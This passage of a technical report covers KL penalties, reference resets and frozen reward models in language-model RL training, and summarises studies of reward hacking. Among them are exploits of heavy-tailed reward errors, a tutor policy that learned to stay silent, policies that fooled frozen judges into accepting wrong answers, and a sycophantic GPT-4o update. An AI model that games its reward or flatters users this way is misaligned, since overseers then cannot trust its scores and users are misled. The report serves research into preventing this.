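| β = 1 | 0.100 | 0.896 | 0.004 | 9.06 | 0.10 | 5.86 |

Of the three settings, only β = 5 improves on the reference policy's true reward, and only slightly. True reward matches the reference policy's near β = 2.6 and peaks near β = 4.2. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who sees only the proxy would choose the setting with the lowest true reward.

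The right β depends on how much the reward model overrates the exploit and how often the reference policy produces it. If the exploit scored 20 instead of 10, β = 5 would also be too weak, and the true reward would fall to 0.88. If the reference policy wrote the exploit once in a million responses instead of once in a thousand, even β = 1 would be safe, with a true reward of 0.95. Developers generally don't know the size of the error or the exploit's frequency in advance.

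The direction of the KL also matters. If the penalty were KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimum at β = 5 would give the exploit 45% of the probability instead of 0.6%, and the good response would keep about half. This direction only slightly penalizes adding a response that the reference policy rarely writes.

### When the reward model's errors have a heavy tail

The largest error in the example was 10, but Kwa and colleagues study errors with no upper bound. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and show that the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

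Their central theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an expected proxy reward as high as anyone likes and a KL as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof moves a tiny amount of probability far into the tail. Take a Pareto distribution, a power law, with P(X > t) = t^(−2) for t above 1. The reference policy writes responses that score over a million with probability 10^(−12). Now raise their combined probability to 0.001, and scale down everything else slightly to make room. The expected proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The KL is

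0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^(−12)) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

Even at β = 5, the penalty is only 0.1, while the expected reward rises by over 1,000. Putting a millionth of the probability on scores above a billion also adds at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. In general, placing probability c/t beyond t adds about c or more to the expected reward and at most roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)) to the KL divergence. In a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, and no choice of β prevents this. The sum Z is infinite at every β, so the formula for the best policy no longer defines a policy.

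If the tail consists of errors, the extra proxy reward brings no extra true reward. In the Pareto case, 99.9% of responses come from the same distribution as before, and the rest are responses that the reward model overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

With an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), moving the same 0.001 of probability to scores above a million produces a KL of about 1,000 nats instead of 0.02. If the KL is limited to 0.02 nats, no policy can raise the mean score from 1 to more than about 1.21. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under a light tail, limiting the KL also limits the gain in expected reward, and that the gain goes to zero as the KL does.

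These calculations concern distributions of scores, but they also apply to language models. Writing a token only appends it to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every reweighting of finished responses corresponds to some set of token probabilities.

The paper's positive result needs stronger assumptions. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward grows without bound as β decreases. Without independence, this result can fail. In a counterexample from the paper, the true reward is normally distributed, and errors occur only for middling responses, whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But they are spread more widely than the true reward, so the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling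 responses. The exploit in the three-response example is similar. Its error is bounded, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply, but a weak penalty still fails because the error falls on a worthless response.

The theorem also proves only that bad policies with a low KL exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a plain penalty, the reward and the KL are more likely to both grow large, which might allow real improvement. They are more worried about set-ups that cap the KL or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. In those set-ups, a policy can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by writing better responses.

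They also find this problem without a KL penalty, in a selection rule that ignores the reference policy's probabilities and keeps responses whose proxy score passes a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and slightly stricter conditions hold, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy score is most likely the result of one huge error.

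### The tails of real reward models

Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the evidence was mixed for Starling's scores on random tokens.

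Since random samples rarely reach the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, far less for that much KL than in the Pareto case. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

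More recently, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) broadly agree about ordinary text. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, they note that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they trained on. They therefore had to create heavy tails to study them, which they did by raising the size of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the stretched scores with β = 1. A stronger reward model, which played no part in training, stood in for the true reward. With the KL penalty and stretched scores, the score from the stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept climbing.

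The collapse did not occur when they replaced the KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure with an adjustable order α (alpha):

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × log Σ π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL. Higher orders put more weight on responses whose probability has grown by a large factor. In the Pareto example, the shift with a KL of 0.02 nats has a divergence of 13.8 nats at order 2, and placing 1,000/t of the probability beyond t gives about the same order-2 divergence however large t is. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

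Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout. Since a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL, part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty rather than its different shape. Their theoretical guarantee also covers only tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scaling, for some positive θ. This includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as the Pareto.

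They also trained policies to exploit a frozen reward model whose scores they had not stretched. The upper tail of the rewards grew heavier under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on normal responses and still give extreme scores to text that is found only through optimisation.

Tails also differ from prompt to prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) had a small model write 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and estimated the shape of the scores' upper tail for each prompt. The estimates ranged from light to heavy. "Heavy" here means that many responses score close to the maximum. Because the scores have a fixed maximum, they cannot be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

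Their method picks among finished responses without training the model, but its weights have the same form as the optimal policies above. A KL penalty weights responses exponentially in the reward, and a chi-squared penalty, a close relative of the order-2 Rényi divergence, weights them linearly. Hsu and colleagues found that exponential weighting suits light tails and linear weighting suits heavy ones, and that a rule choosing between them for each prompt did better than either alone. In the three-response example, a chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives the exploit a share of 0.0055 and a true reward of 0.94, while the KL penalty reaches at most 0.912 for any β.

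### What a small average KL can hide

Developers often watch the average KL during training to see how far the policy has moved, but this average can stay small even when behaviour changes completely on a few prompts. Suppose the policy matches the reference policy on 999 prompts out of 1,000, and on the remaining one always gives a response that the reference policy would give once in a million tries. The KL on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.014. If responses are 500 tokens long, the average per token is below 0.00003, so the change would be nearly invisible on a chart of average KL. The penalty still counts as much against an exploit on that prompt as it would on a common one, because the prompt's rarity reduces its contributions to the average reward and the average KL by the same proportion.

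A few tokens can matter just as much. If the policy raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.99, the KL at that position is about 4.5 nats, but this adds only 0.0045 nats to the per-token average of a 1,000-token response. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems produces changes of this kind. It compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained with SimpleRL and DAPO. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL, showed almost no change at over 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the sparsity.

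The team then had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and replaced its tokens with the trained model's wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per response, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched SimpleRL. For DAPO, replacing about 8% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Swaps in the other direction erased the gains. With 29 base-model tokens per response, SimpleRL fell from 25.5% back to about 8%. These changes improved the model, but a harmful change could be just as sparse and look just as small in an average.

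In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a policy learned a harmful behavior despite a KL limit. The policy played a teacher in a text conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The Mixtral base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. Instead of setting a β, the experiment gave the teacher a fixed total KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, or about 0.08 per token, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of the budget on its first few empty messages. After several empty lines, Mixtral gives another empty line a high probability, so continuing adds almost no KL.

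With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed lowers the KL per token, but it did not make empty lines less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL over a whole response or conversation.

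The experiment also exposes a weakness in the reference policy. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour routine if the reference policy shows it in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. The reference policy only predicts what people write, and a cautious predictor gives some probability to simple behaviour it cannot rule out. The trained policy can therefore stay close to the reference policy while moving much further from the people the reference policy imitates.

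They prove a version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. Once something unprecedented happens, a policy can switch to behaviour that earns nearly maximal reward, with a KL divergence that depends on how simply the event and the reward function can be described. The bound does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and that happens extremely slowly. Real language models are far from this ideal, and Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment supports parts of the argument but does not test the theorem.

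The proposed remedy is to freeze a different reference policy. It would give each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted people gives it, and assign the remaining probability to asking a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit against this reference policy is at least as strict as one against the trusted people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a practical approximation for a large language model.

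## Replacing or removing the reference policy during training

A reference policy that stays frozen for a whole run can limit useful learning. Suppose it solves a mathematics problem once in 100 tries, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that always solves the problem has a KL divergence from the reference of at least 4.6 nats, and each equal gain in accuracy increases the divergence by more than the last. The best policy under the penalty solves the problem only 7% of the time with β = 0.5, but 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it applies equally to correct answers and exploits.

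*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that running the reference policy on every response can also take a lot of computation at scale. Developers can replace the reference with a newer copy from time to time or drop the penalty altogether, but only dropping the penalty saves this computation.

### How a reset works

NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run with reference resets. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and could already write out its reasoning. NVIDIA trained it on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours, with β = 0.0001. When scores on a validation set fell sharply or stopped improving, the team did a hard reset:

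1. They took a recent copy of the policy and made it the new frozen reference. If the copy is the current policy, the KL penalty falls to zero.
2. They reinitialised the optimiser. AdamW, the optimiser they used, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, and the reset discards them.
3. They resumed training, sometimes with new data or settings.

The policy keeps what it has learned, unlike in the policy restarts that some iterated training methods use.

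The first run ended with a sharp drop on Codeforces, a set of programming problems. After a reset, the second run used the same settings, and validation scores rose again. Later runs added instruction-following data, penalised answers that failed to end properly, sampled more responses per prompt and allowed longer responses. After eight runs, the average gains over the starting model were 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

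Those gains come from the whole recipe, and no experiment isolates the effect of the new reference. Even the second run started with both a new reference and a fresh optimiser. NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL term had come to dominate the loss, which made the policy's updates smaller. However, with a KL coefficient of β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 from the objective.

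### Training without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and MiMo among the projects that got strong results without it. In Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests, the penalty kept responses from growing longer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that critics consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. One reason for the penalty also disappears when a program checks the answers, because there is no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to 0 on the grounds that a penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

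NVIDIA replies that the case for dropping the penalty often concerns base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own model was already much better when training began. In NVIDIA's tests, training without a penalty soon narrowed the model to a small range of outputs. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced this effect, as did DAPO's looser limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, and NVIDIA used both.

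The starting point cannot be the whole explanation, though. According to the same survey, the Skywork-OR1 project tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as NVIDIA's. The penalty kept the policy so close to the reference that its AIME 2024 scores levelled off, and the project dropped it.

Practice was still divided in 2026 over whether to keep the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. *KairosVL* (2026) got better results by dropping the penalty for the reasoning stage of training.

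Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference during training. For one 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 also update their reference, through a loss with no separate KL term. Huang, Jiang and colleagues see little consensus on basic choices in the training recipes for leading open models.

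The quality of the reward matters a lot. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with and without a penalty. They first used a program to check the answers, and then a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

| Model and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
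|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty did not help and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points, although the team had not tuned β for this task. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than it started unless it had a penalty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) likewise found that β = 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a model trained on its own confidence.

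However, the penalty is sometimes necessary even when the reward is exact. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained models on mathematics and on answering questions with a search engine. When they trained all of a model's weights, they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse.

### What repeated resets add up to

Resets keep β the same but weaken the overall limit on how far the policy can move. Let π₀ be the original reference policy, and suppose each round of training reaches its optimum. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the first round gives

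π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". π₁ is the reference for the second round, so

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β).

Each further round multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(β/k)).

This is the optimum of a single run at strength β/k, where k is the number of training rounds, including the first. Five rounds of training therefore replace the reference four times.

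For the mathematics problem above, five rounds at β = 0.5 raise the success rate to 99.6%, the same as one run at β = 0.1. The same calculation gives a worse result in the earlier three-response example, where the reward model overrates a rare exploit. The table starts from β = 5, the safest setting in that example.

| Round | Equivalent β for one run | Exploit's share | True reward | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
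|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.006 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.036 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.188 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.586 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.896 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 5.86 |

Five rounds bring the exploit's share back to about 0.90. The policy never gets more than 0.39 nats from its current reference, but it finishes 5.86 nats from the original. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original and measure the divergence from it too. With further rounds, the policy approaches whichever response has the highest proxy reward.

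### Why resets can still improve the true reward

Ackermann and colleagues derived the same β/k result, then tested it by training models to summarise Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, which they used to train a smaller proxy reward model. They compared a run at β = 0.3, with a reset every 200 steps, against a run at β = 0.06 without resets. According to the formula, the two runs should match after five rounds.

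At step 1,200, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the fixed β values tested matched the resets. Another schedule kept the original reference and divided β by the round number, which gives the same optimum as resetting in every round. It did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

They repeated the comparison with four models. The percentages show how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

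| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The derivation concerns only the optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. Two policies with the same proxy reward can also have different true rewards. The path that training takes can therefore matter.

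Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply the proxy reward peaks. At a sharp peak, a small change to the weights lowers the reward a lot, and they argue that exploits often lie on such peaks. In each round, the gradient grew at first and shrank only after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, where the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately. The next reset then anchored the policy in that region. A weaker penalty towards the original model would not do this. This also explains why longer rounds generally worked better. Rounds of 400 steps took too much compute, so they settled on 200.

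Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, but language models choose among discrete tokens. They also acknowledge that the reward model can be wrong in a flat region. To test the idea more directly, they replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 59.2%, against 52.8% with a fixed reference and 49.2% with resets. Resets therefore don't always beat a fixed reference. When the team repeated the whole procedure three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets did better only once.

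Huang and colleagues give a different reason why the path matters. With a fixed reference, the policy can get close to the maximum reward only if β is small. But a small β lets training make the best response less likely early on, as long as the average reward rises. They construct a problem in which the original model gives a best response at least one time in six. Plain gradient ascent first makes that response extremely rare, and the gradient almost vanishes. Recovery then takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. This happens at any β, and also without a penalty, even when the gradients are exact.

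Resets avoid the problem because β can stay large and each round only has to make a small improvement. Let C be the average number of tries the original model needs to produce a best response. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends close enough to its optimum, the shortfall after k rounds is at most

β log(2C) / k.

With β = 1 and C = 6, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 25 rounds. On most prompts, the policy from every round gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did.

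In this theorem, the best response is the one with the highest reward in training. If that reward comes from a faulty reward model, the best response may be an exploit, in which case the theorem guarantees that training will find the exploit. The theory therefore supports resets most strongly when the reward is accurate. Huang and colleagues' bounds on the total number of training steps apply only to simplified policies that learn weights on fixed features.

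### References that follow the policy

A reference can also move gradually, like a target network with soft updates. Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. On seven question-answering datasets, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 31.2% to 34.8%. The moving average takes no more memory than a fixed reference. In a later comparison that used a more precise estimate of the KL, the best setting moved the reference 1% of the way towards the policy every 10 steps.

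Their equations for small weight changes show how this differs from a fixed reference. Suppose the reward keeps pushing the policy in one direction. A fixed reference eventually stops it, at the point where the penalty balances the reward. A moving reference only slows it down, to a fraction

ρ / (ρ + c)

of its speed without a penalty. Here ρ is the share of the gap that the reference closes at each step, and c is the step size times β times a measure of how strongly the policy's outputs respond to the weights. If ρ and c are both 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half speed. If c is above 2 − ρ, the updates overshoot by more each time and training becomes unstable.

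A designer can also keep the reference partly anchored to the original model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a reference proportional to π_t^α π₀^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy. At α = 0 the reference is fixed, and at α = 1 every round begins with a full reset. If the reward stays the same and α is below 1, repeated rounds lead to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / ((1 − α)β)),

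which is the optimum of a single run at strength (1 − α)β. In the three-response example, β = 5 and α = 0.8 bring the exploit's share to about 0.90, but no further. At α = 1, nothing stops it from continuing to rise.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the reward changes as well, because a response's score is its chance of beating another sampled response. A share λ of the sampling comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The results can be unstable when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability ½ + a, and the original reference and the fixed source favour none of them. In this report's notation, where a larger β means a stronger penalty, a policy that starts near an even split oscillates and never settles if

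α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

With full resets, this holds whenever any of the sampling comes from the current policy. For preferences of any kind, the policy is certain to converge if

α + λN / (2β) < 1,

where N is the largest factor by which the matrix of win probabilities, minus ½ in every entry, can stretch a vector. For a cycle with a = 0.4, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the policy oscillates if α is above 0.89, and convergence is certain if α is below 0.31. A stronger penalty, more sampling from the fixed source or a firmer anchor to the original model all make the loop more stable.

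If preferences instead form a consistent ranking with clear differences between the responses, full resets eventually give all the probability to the top response. A partial anchor preserves some variety, but less as λ/((1 − α)β) grows.

Chen and colleagues ran these updates on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They used 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Raising α or weakening the penalty led to larger oscillations on average in the cyclic sets and to more concentrated policies in the ranked ones. The researchers simulated a policy choosing among four responses and did not train a language model. The cycles may also be partly artificial, because each pair of responses was compared on a single quality, such as helpfulness, picked at random for that pair.

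## Reward models and judges that stay fixed

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but the scorer determines which changes are rewarded. The scorer is usually a reward model or a judge, which is a language model that grades responses. If the scorer keeps learning from data that the policy can influence, it can end up giving high scores to whatever the policy produces. Freezing the scorer prevents this, but its errors also stay fixed, so the policy can learn to exploit them throughout training.

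### What a frozen reward model prevents

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) used seven tasks in which an agent can collect reward without doing its job. In Rocks and Diamonds, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 point per step. A rock there loses 1 point per step, but earns 10 once the agent presses a switch. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm should reach for a target, but it gets 50 points for holding its tip inside one small region for 15 steps. Agents trained on these rewards learned to exploit such bonuses.

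The paper's Freeze RM baseline works as follows:

1. The agent gathers experience without the bonus. For the four grid-world tasks, this comes from a version of the task with the loophole removed. For the three simulated robots, it comes from random movements, which almost never trigger the bonus.
2. A reward model learns to predict the reward from these data, and its weights are then frozen.
3. The policy and its value network keep training in the full task, but on the frozen model's predictions instead of the paid reward.

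If the reward model kept training, it would learn to match the reward the agent receives and would soon predict 10 points for a rock. Opryshko and colleagues say they froze it because the baseline would otherwise behave like ordinary training. With the reward model frozen, the agent matched an "oracle", an agent trained on the true reward, in five of the seven tasks. Freezing the policy as well gave much worse results on the robot tasks.

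In Absent Supervisor, one of the two failures, the shortest path crosses a punishment cell that the agent should always avoid. A supervisor was always present in the pretraining data but only half the time in the full task, so the reward model had to score situations it had not been trained on. In nine of ten runs, true performance ended below the oracle's worst run. The task's reward also stayed low, which suggests that the policy was following the reward model's errors rather than exploiting the task's loophole.

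The other failure was in Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The reward the policy received rose above the maximum possible from real watering, while its true performance fell. Freezing the reward model's weights does not prevent this when the policy can alter the reward model's input.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, Freeze RM matched the oracle on average, but in one run the policy drove its predicted return far above any achievable value while its true performance collapsed.

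The paper's main method keeps updating the reward model but screens its training data. When a received reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program simulates further training with and without the new experience. It discards the experience if including it leads to a policy that the current reward model and value network rate lower. The method did about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks, although in Tomato Watering it needed a simulation of the true state. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

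### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy trains against a frozen reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, as Ackermann and colleagues later did. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

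The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score, measured from its starting level, follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

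α governs the early gain and β governs how quickly it erodes. Each method has its own pair of values. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

With made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Ten samples already give 0.90, and 60,000 give 1.16, so most of the benefit comes early and the decline after the peak is slow. For reinforcement learning, the table uses α = 0.5 and two values of β, also made up.

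| KL from initial policy (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 150 | −0.01 | 1.52 |

The first column of scores peaks at about 20 nats and the second at about 106. Reducing β by a quarter therefore allows five times as much KL before the true reward starts to fall. In the experiments, larger reward models had lower β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly depended on size.

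Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Policy size mattered less than expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

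One question in the study is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From 10 candidates, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a sensible answer about potholes. Gold scores for single questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average across questions.

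Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens. If the proxy were simply the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error of equal variance, the gold score would not fall, because each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward on average. Heavy-tailed errors, however, can cancel the gains from optimisation, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

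*Lecture 9*, by Lambert, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on held-out examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher proxy scores even on held-out prompts, so testing it on new prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem. Lambert's production example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to roll back three days later because the model validated almost anything users said. Part of the reward came from a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this part overpowered the main rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

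### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curves in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

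Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit.

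In this model, the responses have independent, normally distributed rewards. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the others. The best of N responses has a reward roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average, so once the policy has found the best response in the data, more optimisation cannot help. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because picking the best of N samples uses about log N nats of it.

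The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the budget requires roughly squaring that number. Over the experiments' range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root grows by a factor of only 1.4.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across training sets, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished responses and did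 not train a policy, so the rule is untested for full reinforcement learning. The rule also gives only a ceiling on the gold score and does not describe the decline after the peak.

### How the judge's capability matters

A judge can replace a reward model when nobody has collected preference labels. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the time a frozen judge lasts before the policy learns to exploit it depends on the judge's absolute ability or on how much better it is than the policy. The study paired Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges from several model families, in 12 combinations, and trained the policies on GSM8K. The judge was given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Training used no KL penalty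 and ran for 150 to 250 steps.

The table covers the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 0.33 on 200 held-out problems. The AUC, measured before training, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction measures how much the judge's acceptance of wrong answers has risen, where 0 means no change and 1 means it accepts them all.

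| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
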